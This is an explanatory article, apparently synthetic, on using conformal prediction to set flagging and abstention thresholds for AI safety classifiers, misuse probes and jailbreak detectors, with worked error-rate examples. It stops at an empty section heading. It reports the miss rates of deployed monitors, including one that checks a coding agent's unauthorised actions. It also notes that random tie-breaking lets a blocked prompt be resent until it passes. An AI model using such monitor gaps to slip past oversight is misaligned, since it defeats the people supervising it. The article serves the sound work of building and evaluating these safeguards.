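# Conformal prediction for setting trust and abstention thresholds in AI safety classifiers, and the problem of choosing thresholds on the evaluation data

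## What does a safety classifier's threshold decide?

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt, response or proposed action is to be harmful. Companies that offer AI models to the public use these classifiers to catch misuse, and operators of online platforms use them to moderate posts. Someone must choose a threshold for the score, and the system flags cases that reach it and lets the rest pass. The threshold determines how many harmless cases the system flags and how many harmful ones it lets through.

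Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing thresholds. A developer runs the classifier on a separate set of labelled examples and uses their scores to set a threshold with a bound on the error rate. The bound holds for any classifier, provided that new cases resemble the examples. Many developers work less formally, trying out thresholds on a labelled data set and keeping the one that does best. If they then report results on the same data set, the classifier will tend to look better than it is.

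### From a score to a decision

Safety classifiers produce their scores in different ways. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models trained for moderation. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge a text. A third option, the probe, takes the least compute. It is a small model that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers the larger model computes internally while producing its answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if that number is above the threshold and lets it pass otherwise.

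Two thresholds give three outcomes. A prompt passes if its score is below the lower threshold, and the system flags it if the score is above the upper one. In between, the classifier abstains from an automatic verdict, and the case goes to a person or a stronger model. Both are trust thresholds, scores beyond which the operator acts on the classifier's verdict without review. Kramár and colleagues built such a system with a probe as the classifier, and found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. A system can also use more than two thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses three to separate emails that are cleared automatically, reviewed by an analyst, escalated to a specialist or blocked automatically.

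### Two kinds of error

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Each threshold gives one FPR and one miss rate, a pair called an operating point. Raising the threshold never increases the FPR or decreases the miss rate, so moving the threshold of a fixed classifier to improve one rate risks worsening the other.

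Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a deployed classifier that decides whether a coding agent can act without asking its user. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stops. After both stages, the false positive rate is 0.4% and the miss rate is 17%. The developers adjust the classifier by changing the wording of its instructions rather than a numerical threshold, but the trade-off between false positives and misses is the same. The false positive rate comes from 10,000 real actions and the miss rate from only 52, so the 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

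Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes more often. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that the first model would overwhelm a team of reviewers with false alarms while the second would let most of the harmful items through.

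### One day of traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and 1% of them are harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%, so more than half of the flagged prompts are harmless. If the FPR is really 1.5%, false alarms rise to 1,485 and precision drops to about 38%.

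Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, as well as on the classifier:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

At 90% recall, 100,000 prompts a day work out as follows.

| Harmful share | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.62 |
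| 1% | 1.5% | 900 | 1,485 | 38% | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.15 |

Bista and colleagues make the same calculation for a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. The half-point rise in FPR increases the number of legitimate emails awaiting review each day from about 500 to about 750. They also measured how prevalence affects precision. A classifier they built on the language model BERT had a precision of 99% on a test set in which half of the emails were malicious, but 71% at a prevalence of 2% with the same threshold.

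The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Like precision, it depends on how common harm is in the data, so an F1 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to performance on a service where harm is rare. F1 also changes with the threshold. Users of guard models commonly leave the threshold at 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such models in Southeast Asian languages, found that the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. If those two models were compared with another at 0.5, the difference in F1 would partly reflect the choice of threshold.

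The best operating point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hu scores a moderator by (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × λ × miss rate, where λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and lower scores are better. With λ at 1 and harmful content at 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B scores best of the models compared, despite its 54% miss rate. That result is somewhat suspect, because at a prevalence of 1% a moderator that never flags anything would score better still, and OLMo only overtakes it once λ reaches about 21. The classifier in the running example beats never flagging once λ passes 1.1.

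Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with ten times as much weight on the FPR for ordinary traffic as on a miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates and there are 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one at 1% prevalence, one missed attack still counts about as much as ten false alarms.

Companies reach FPRs far below 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, while its predecessor had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With the example's 99,000 harmless prompts a day, the new system would refuse about 50 and its predecessor would add about 376 refusals. The first stage can have a higher FPR than the system as a whole, because the exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier before any refusal.

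### Why AUROC fixes no operating point

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

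AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks inputs, which matters because no threshold can fix poor ranking. But it averages over all FPRs, most of which no operator would accept. In the running example, an FPR of 30% would mean 29,700 false alarms a day. Two classifiers with equal AUROC can differ greatly at the low FPRs a deployed system needs.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the gap between AUROC and recall at a low FPR. They tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in the internal signals of four language models. The highest average AUROC was 0.962. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, the detector with that score caught 17% of the attacks, and no detector of this kind averaged more than 42%. In the running example, 17% recall would leave about 830 harmful prompts a day unflagged.

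A report can avoid the problem by stating recall at a fixed FPR. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation it has just had. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% FPR, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure recall against the stronger classifier's flags, so they don't count harm that both miss.

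### Which data do which job

Developers fit a classifier on training data. They then use a tuning set, which many papers call a validation set, to choose between models, prompts, scoring methods and other settings. Once these are fixed, they use a calibration set only to set the threshold and a test set only to measure the finished system. Held-out validation measures the system on unused data from the same source as the development data. External validation uses data from another source, period, population or team, without refitting anything.

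Bista and colleagues split 39,935 emails into 26,202 for training, 3,742 for tuning, 2,000 for calibration and 7,991 for testing. Their calibration set contains only legitimate emails because they wanted to bound the false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues took a step towards external validation by keeping the prompts in their data sets separate and also drawing them from different kinds of use. They chose thresholds on ordinary traffic that contained no coding requests, then tested on ordinary traffic that contained only coding requests.

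A threshold chosen on a calibration set is reliable only to the extent that later cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal prediction makes this precise by assuming exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new cases would not change their joint probability. For example, if the 2,000 calibration emails and one legitimate email from tomorrow are ranked together by score, the guarantee holds if tomorrow's email is equally likely to have any rank. A new group of customers who write differently could break this assumption even if the classifier stays the same.

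### Calibration and coverage

Both words have two meanings in this field, and papers on moderation use them freely. Probability calibration makes stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases a classifier gives a 70% chance of harm are harmful. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds behind every score by one constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu fitted a constant of 9, which turns a stated 99% into about 62%. Across the six general-purpose models, the method cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed no verdicts, because it preserves the order of the cases and leaves a score of 50% at 50%. A threshold other than 50% would have to move with the scores to select the same cases.

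Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the ranks of the scores on a calibration set. It works with any score that ranks cases, even if the score isn't a believable probability. A classifier's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated while its threshold is badly chosen, or the reverse.

In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. A prediction set is the list of labels that the method has not ruled out: "harmless", "harmful", or both when the score leaves the matter open. In selective classification, which studies classifiers that may abstain, "coverage" means the share of cases the classifier answers. A classifier that always returned both labels would have 100% coverage in the conformal sense but would answer nothing. Below, "coverage" has only the conformal meaning, and the share of cases answered is called the "answer rate".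 The error rate among answered cases is the selective risk. In Hu's data, Gemma-2-9B was wrong on 17% of all items but on only 8% of the half it was most confident about.

An operator who wants to run a classifier at a 1% false positive rate needs to know how to set a threshold with a guarantee on that rate, and whether the performance reported at that threshold is real. Published evaluations often leave the second question open. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the text that AI agents read, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a deployed system would have to set its threshold in advance.

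## How does conformal calibration turn scores into a threshold?

To get a false-positive rate of about 1%, an operator could score many harmless prompts and put the threshold just under the highest 1% of the scores. Conformal prediction does nearly the same thing, but it makes a small correction to the threshold's rank and comes with a proof that bounds the error rate for any classifier and any number of examples.

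Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998. Vovk and Gammerman developed it with their students and wrote the first book on it, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), with Glenn Shafer. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace related ideas back to the 1940s, when Samuel Wilks worked on tolerance regions, which are ranges computed from a sample to contain a stated share of a population. The original method refits the model for each possible label of a new case. Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, fits the model once and sets other data aside for calibration. It takes much less computation, and practitioners use it more often.

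### The steps of split conformal prediction

1. Train the classifier and fix everything about it, including its instructions and settings.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a label fits an input. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
3. Compute this score for each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
4. Choose the tolerated error rate, α. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
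5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set consists of the labels that score q or less.

With 1,000 calibration prompts and an α of 0.1, k is 901, because 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, which rounds up to 901. If the 901st smallest score is 0.35, a label enters the prediction set when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.65. A prompt with an 80% probability of harm gets the set {harmful}. A prompt with a 50% probability gets an empty set, because neither label reaches 0.65. With a weaker classifier, the 901st score might be 0.6. A label would then need a probability of at least 0.4, and the 50% prompt would get both labels. An operator can treat both the empty set and the two-label set as abstentions.

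Any nonconformity score gives a valid bound, but some scores produce sets too large to be useful. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, stresses that the size and usefulness of the sets depend heavily on the choice of score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

### Why the bound holds

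The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The developer fixed the classifier before using the calibration set, so the same scoring rule applies to the calibration cases and the new case. If these n + 1 cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new case's score, computed with its true label, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

The prediction set contains the true label if the new score is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new one, or in other words when the new score's rank among all n + 1 is k or lower. The chance of that is k out of n + 1:

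coverage = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Without ties, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so coverage is never far above the target. Ties can only raise coverage, because a label whose score equals q stays in the set. A classifier that returns only a few distinct scores can therefore get a much more cautious threshold than its operator asked for.

The proof makes no assumption about how good the classifier is or how its scores are distributed, but it does require calibration data that the developer didn't train on. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so nonconformity scores on the training examples run low. A threshold set from those scores would exclude the true labels of new cases too often.

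### A threshold for false alarms

Operators of safety classifiers often care more about the false-positive rate than about overall coverage. To bound it, they need only harmless calibration examples. The classifier's harm score can serve directly as the nonconformity score, since a higher value means that the label "harmless" fits worse. For each new case, the operator computes a conformal p-value:

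p = (1 + number of harmless calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The system flags the case if p is at most α. A harmless case is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, and the system flags it only if its score is among the top α(n + 1), rounded down, so the chance of flagging it is at most α. Bista and colleagues set the thresholds of their phishing filter this way.

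Suppose there are 19 harmless calibration prompts and α is 0.1. The three highest scores are 0.91, 0.74 and 0.62. A new prompt that scores 0.80 has one calibration score above it, so p is 2/20, or 0.10, and the system flags it. A prompt that scores 0.70 has two above it, so p is 3/20, or 0.15, and it passes. The threshold is therefore the second-highest calibration score, 0.74, and the system flags any prompt that scores above it. A new harmless prompt has a 10% chance of ranking in the top two of all 20 prompts.

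The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless prompt, not the probability that the prompt is harmless. That probability also depends on how common harmful prompts are and how they score. In the running example with a 1% false-positive rate, more than half of the flagged prompts are harmless, even though all flagged prompts have a p-value of 0.01 or less.

A valid threshold does not make a classifier good at detecting harmful prompts. If a classifier returned random numbers, conformal calibration would still hold its false-positive rate to 1%, but the classifier would catch only about 1% of harmful prompts.

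A new score above every calibration score gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). The system therefore cannot flag anything unless 1/(n + 1) is at most α. An α of 0.01 needs at least 99 harmless examples, and an α of 0.001 needs at least 999. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest harmless score, so one harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless could raise it and let many attacks through.

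With 1,000 harmless examples and an α of 0.01, conformal calibration sets the threshold at the 10th-highest score. Plain counting would set it at the 11th-highest, because exactly ten scores, or 1%, lie above that one, but the expected false-positive rate would then be 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. The correction moves the threshold by only one rank, so at this sample size most of the benefit comes from using fresh data and fixing the threshold before deployment.

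### From an average to the calibration set in hand

The bound holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but an operator draws one set and applies its threshold to millions of prompts. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring harmless prompts, the threshold will be too low until someone recalibrates.

If the examples are independent draws from the same traffic and no scores tie, the exact distribution of the realised false-positive rate is known. The share of all harmless prompts that score higher than a randomly drawn harmless prompt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier. The false-positive rate at the r-th highest of n calibration scores therefore has the same distribution as the r-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r.

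With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, r is 10 and the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets would give a rate above 1%, and about 7% would give one above 1.5%. For a service with 99,000 harmless prompts a day, the middle 95% of calibration sets would produce between about 480 and 1,700 false alarms a day.

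An operator who wants assurance about the one threshold in use must choose a stricter rank. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the exact condition. Consider the 1% of harmless prompts with the highest scores. The realised rate exceeds 1% only if fewer than r of the calibration examples come from this group, because the r-th highest calibration score then lies below it. Each example comes from the group with a probability of 1%, so their number follows a binomial distribution, and for a general α

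P(realised rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1)

For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. With 1,000 examples and an α of 0.01, it is 2.9% for r = 5 and 6.6% for r = 6, so the threshold moves from the 10th-highest harmless score to the 5th-highest. The calibration set needs at least 299 examples, because even the highest score (r = 1) meets the condition only when 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Target false-positive rate | Harmless examples needed for the average guarantee | Harmless examples needed for 95% confidence |
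|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

The last row is about the refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its two-stage system on real traffic.

The stricter rule lowers recall somewhat because its higher threshold lets more attacks through. At the 5th-highest of 1,000 scores, the expected false-positive rate is 0.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept. More data reduces the loss of recall. With 10,000 harmless examples, the threshold for 95% confidence is about the 84th-highest score, and the expected rate is about 0.84%.

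Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) quotes it as the standard result for split conformal prediction. The margin is too large for low error rates. With 1,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, it is 3.9 percentage points, so the formula can't support a 1% target. That target would need about 15,000 examples, fifty times as many as the exact condition requires.

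Other papers use the exact approach in working procedures. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) finds the least cautious rank that meets a target such as "90% coverage with 90% confidence". *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses the same kind of binomial bound to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each question so that at least one is likely to be acceptable. The system abstains if even the maximum number of answers can't meet the target.

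The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, but this one relies on the Beta distribution, which requires independent examples. A thousand prompts written by fifty users are not independent, so thresholds calibrated on them could vary more than the figures above suggest. The guarantee is also specific to split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the original version, which refits the model for each candidate label, can satisfy the average bound and still have zero coverage for a share of data sets close to α.

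### When overall coverage hides the rare class

The general procedure uses one threshold for both labels and bounds the error rate over all cases together. When harmful prompts are rare, the overall error rate can be low even if the classifier misses most of them. For example, if 1% of prompts are harmful, a rule that returns {harmless} for every prompt has 99% coverage, which satisfies an α of 0.01, but it misses every harmful prompt.

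Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, express the problem as an identity. Overall coverage is an average of the two classes' coverage, weighted by their shares, so if it is exactly on target, then

target − rare-class coverage = (common share / rare share) × (common-class coverage − target)

At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Overall coverage can then meet a 90% target with only 90.9% coverage of harmless prompts, even if coverage of harmful prompts is zero.

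The rare class is usually the one that falls short, although the identity would also allow the common class to do so. A model trained mostly on common cases tends to give rare labels low probabilities, and so high nonconformity scores, and common cases make up most of the ranking that determines q.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov measured the effect on four data sets of molecules, with a 90% coverage target. One data set was for predicting whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier, and 23% of its compounds belonged to the rare class. Coverage was 90.2% overall, but 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare one. The usual checks did not reveal this gap, since the model had an AUROC of 0.916 and its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by only about four percentage points on average. A graph network and a pretrained chemical language model had the same problem.

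*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) is a larger benchmark that tests seven kinds of classifier on 15 imbalanced data sets from finance, medicine, industry and other fields. Each data set was run with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random splits. With a single threshold and a 90% target, coverage of the rare class averaged 30.5%. On a data set of truck failures, where 1.7% of cases were failures, coverage of failures was 0.8% with gradient-boosted models.

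The operator can fix this by calibrating each class separately, computing one threshold from the harmless examples and another from the harmful ones. A label enters the prediction set if its score is within the threshold for that label. The ranking proof then applies within each class, so coverage is at least 1 − α for both harmless and harmful cases. This is called class-conditional calibration, and it is a case of what Vovk and colleagues call Mondrian conformal prediction. In the benchmark, it raised average coverage of the rare class to 92.2%.

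| Data set | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, one threshold | Rare-class coverage, a threshold per class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov |
| Blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov |
| Credit default | 22% | 57.7% | 90.3% | Singh and colleagues |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov |
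| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov |
| Truck failure | 1.7% | 0.8% | 89.8% | Singh and colleagues |

None of these data sets concerns AI safety. The identity holds for any classifier, but the size of the gap depends on how rare the rare class is and how well the classifier separates the classes. The gap would be much smaller for a safety classifier that gave nearly all harmful prompts a high probability of harm.

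Class-conditional calibration restores coverage largely by leaving more cases undecided. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, the share of cases without a single-label prediction rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. On the clinical-trial data, the average prediction set grew to 1.75 labels out of two, so at least three quarters of the compounds got both labels. The classifier could rarely tell toxic compounds from safe ones with the required reliability, which was not apparent when both classes shared a single threshold.

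Class-conditional calibration gives a safety classifier its two trust thresholds. The system flags prompts that score above a threshold set from the harmless examples, as in the one-sided rule, and lets prompts pass without review if they score below a threshold set from the harmful examples. Vovk points out that the two classes can have different error rates, and gives the example of spam filters, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* applies the approach to passport-style photographs.

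That 2026 paper states the resulting bound for automatic approval. The system approves a photo only if its prediction set is exactly {compliant}. A photo that breaks the rules can therefore be approved only if its set omits the true label, which happens with probability at most α under class-conditional calibration.

Harmful examples can be hard to find in sufficient numbers. Limiting the share of harmful prompts that pass without review to 5% requires at least 19 harmful examples for a guarantee that holds on average, and 59 for one that holds with 95% confidence. If 1% of prompts are harmful, annotators would have to label about 5,900 randomly chosen prompts to find 59. Attacks written by testers are easier to collect, but the guarantee then applies to attacks like theirs, which may not resemble those of real users.

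Even with a bound for each class, the operator doesn't know how often the system will abstain or how often its automatic verdicts will be wrong (the selective risk). Zwart shows that rules with the same coverage can differ widely in both rates, and so proposes measuring them on a separate set of examples after fixing the thresholds. Bounding the selective risk takes a different calculation.

### Why no method can cover every individual input

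Errors can also concentrate in one class. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. Similarly, a moderation system with a false-positive rate of about 1% could flag 0.5% of harmless prompts in English and 10% of those in a language that makes up a twentieth of the traffic.

Ideally, the set would contain the right label with probability at least 1 − α for each individual input. Without further assumptions about the data, a method can achieve this only by returning sets that are almost useless. Vovk proved this for classification, building on a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the proof.

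If a method achieves coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then it must include each of the two labels with a probability of at least 1 − α at any input x that has no chance of appearing in the calibration set. To see why, suppose a small share ε of the traffic is replaced by copies of x with one of the labels. In the changed traffic this label is correct for x, so the method must include it with a probability of at least 1 − α. A calibration set of n examples contains one of the copies with a probability of at most nε, and otherwise it looks just like a set drawn from the original traffic. On the original traffic, the method must therefore include the label with a probability of at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 1 − α.

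The same argument works for the other label, so the average set for x contains at least 2(1 − α) labels. With an α of 0.01, the average is at least 1.98, so nearly every prompt gets both labels. A rule that ignored the prompt, returning both labels 99% of the time and an empty set otherwise, would do just as well.

Strictly, the theorem applies to inputs that have zero probability of recurring. Some prompts recur word for word, and an operator could calibrate on the copies of a very common one. The argument still holds approximately for a prompt so rare that it is unlikely to appear in the calibration set.

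An operator can guarantee coverage for each group of inputs if they define the groups without looking at the calibration data. They calibrate each group separately, as with classes, so each group needs its own minimum number of examples. A 1% false-positive rate in each of ten languages takes at least 990 harmless examples in total for the average guarantee, or 2,990 for 95% confidence in each language. These thresholds don't bound the false-positive rate for a particular topic within a language.

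An operator can also protect groups without identifying them, by using a lower α for all traffic. Suppose the aim is a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of harmless traffic. An overall rate of 0.1% is enough, because even if every false positive fell within one such group, they would amount to at most 1% of it. However, lowering α raises the threshold for everyone, so the classifier misses more attacks. For the corresponding problem with numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the width of the prediction intervals, which suggests that no method can do much better than lowering α without further assumptions.

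## What does conformal calibration do for classifiers built on language models?

A threshold can satisfy its error bound and still be useless. This happens easily with language models, because many of them give only a few distinct values when asked for a probability. Bista and colleagues measured the consequences in a filter that detects unwanted email rather than misuse of AI. Two of their three classifiers were older general-purpose models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, but the problem also affects newer models and safety classifiers.

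### Four ways to aim for 1%

The 39,935 emails came from four public collections. About 29% of the unwanted emails were phishing and the rest were spam. The developers trained BERT on part of the data. They gave Claude and GPT-4o only each email's subject and body and asked for the probability that it was phishing.

For each classifier, the developers set a threshold in four ways, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. They set three on the tuning set, which contained 1,705 legitimate emails. The first used raw scores, the second used temperature-scaled scores, and the third used scores after isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. They set the fourth, a conformal threshold, on 2,000 separate legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails.

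| Classifier | Distinct scores | Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | Raw, from tuning data | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | 1,176 | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Raw, from tuning data | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | Raw, from tuning data | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw threshold for all three classifiers. Isotonic regression also gave the same results for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised BERT's false-positive rate to 1.3%.

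The conformal threshold met the target every time, but chance alone can't explain why Claude's other thresholds missed it by so much. At a 4% false positive rate, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate tuning emails would have been above the threshold, and a 1% limit allows 17. The most likely cause is how the rules handle ties. If the 99th percentile of the legitimate scores is 0.7, a rule that flags every email scoring 0.7 or more also flags every legitimate email tied at 0.7, so it may flag far more than 1% of legitimate emails. The conformal rule counts those ties when setting the threshold. A tuning-set rule that did the same would probably have chosen the same score, so the comparison may exaggerate how much conformal calibration itself helped.

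### Why ten scores leave so few thresholds

With 2,000 calibration emails and an α of 0.01, the conformal rule flags a score only if at most 19 calibration emails score that high or higher. GPT-4o gave its top scores to about 0.1% of legitimate emails, or two in 2,000. Including the next score down would raise this to about 1.5%, or 30 in 2,000, which is over the limit. No threshold falls between the two, so the system can flag only the top scores and has to let through the 32% of unwanted emails that received the next score down.

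Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't help, because emails with the same score still share a score after the adjustment. Fitting both methods on class-balanced data didn't change any decisions for Claude or GPT-4o.

Changing the target often doesn't change the threshold. GPT-4o's threshold was the same for every target tested from 0.1% to 1%, and Claude's was the same at 1% and 5%. This is a problem for systems with several tiers. For example, Bista and colleagues' filter blocks emails with a conformal p-value of 0.005 or less and sends those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist. With GPT-4o's scores, the specialist would have received none of the test emails.

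Newer models also use few of the available values when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

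Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes-or-no tasks, in 25 combinations of model and data set. They counted how many confidence thresholds an operator could choose from when deciding which verdicts to accept. The median was six, even though the scores often ranked cases well. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations tested.

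The probabilities that a model assigns to words such as "safe" and "unsafe" as it writes its verdict give a finer score than its stated confidence. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores on nine safety benchmarks. When QwQ-32B answered without reasoning first, it caught 30.6% of harmful cases with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence, at a 1% false-positive rate. Stated confidence caught no harmful cases on five of the nine benchmarks. The two scores ranked cases similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, and Chegini and colleagues attribute much of the difference in detection to the coarseness of stated confidence.

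Token probabilities aren't always available, and Sun and colleagues could get them for only two of their nine models. The probabilities can also bunch at the extremes, especially when a model reasons before its verdict. QwQ-32B's recall from token probabilities fell from 30.6% without reasoning to 16.8% with it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning guard model with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, that model keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

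### Averaging runs and breaking ties at random

Bista and colleagues tried to get finer scores from GPT-4o by running it with random sampling, so that the same email could get a different score each time. A single run produced 33 distinct scores, but recall at the conformal threshold was only 28.5%, about half the level with ten fixed scores, so the extra values were evidently mostly noise. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%. The false-positive rate was 0.5% both with a single run and with averaging. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so it can improve the ranking of emails as well as add possible thresholds. It also triples the cost, and the developer has to fix the number of runs before calibration.

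However, more queries don't always improve the ranking. Sun and colleagues asked each model ten sub-questions about a case and combined the answers with a fitted formula. The median number of usable levels rose from 6 to 228, but the ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Asking ten rewordings of the original question instead improved the ranking in 9 combinations.

Another approach is to break ties at random. If G calibration scores are higher than the new score and E are equal to it, the randomised p-value is

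p = (G + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula spreads tied cases evenly over the range of ranks they share, as *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) sets out. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this kind of randomisation makes coverage exactly 1 − α.

For GPT-4o, random tie-breaking raised recall from 56.4% to 80.0%, at an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The emails tied just below the old threshold included 32% of the unwanted emails and 1.4% of the legitimate ones, and the new rule effectively flags about 70% of that tied group at random. Claude's recall rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%, because its threshold was already close to the target.

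A random draw decided the verdict for 17.2% of GPT-4o's test emails, and two runs of the draw disagreed on 7.0%. Bista and colleagues prefer fixed verdicts because an analyst would otherwise see identical emails treated differently. With a safety classifier, a user could also resend a blocked prompt until a draw let it through, unless the system used the same random number each time for the same text.

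### A choice among existing operating points

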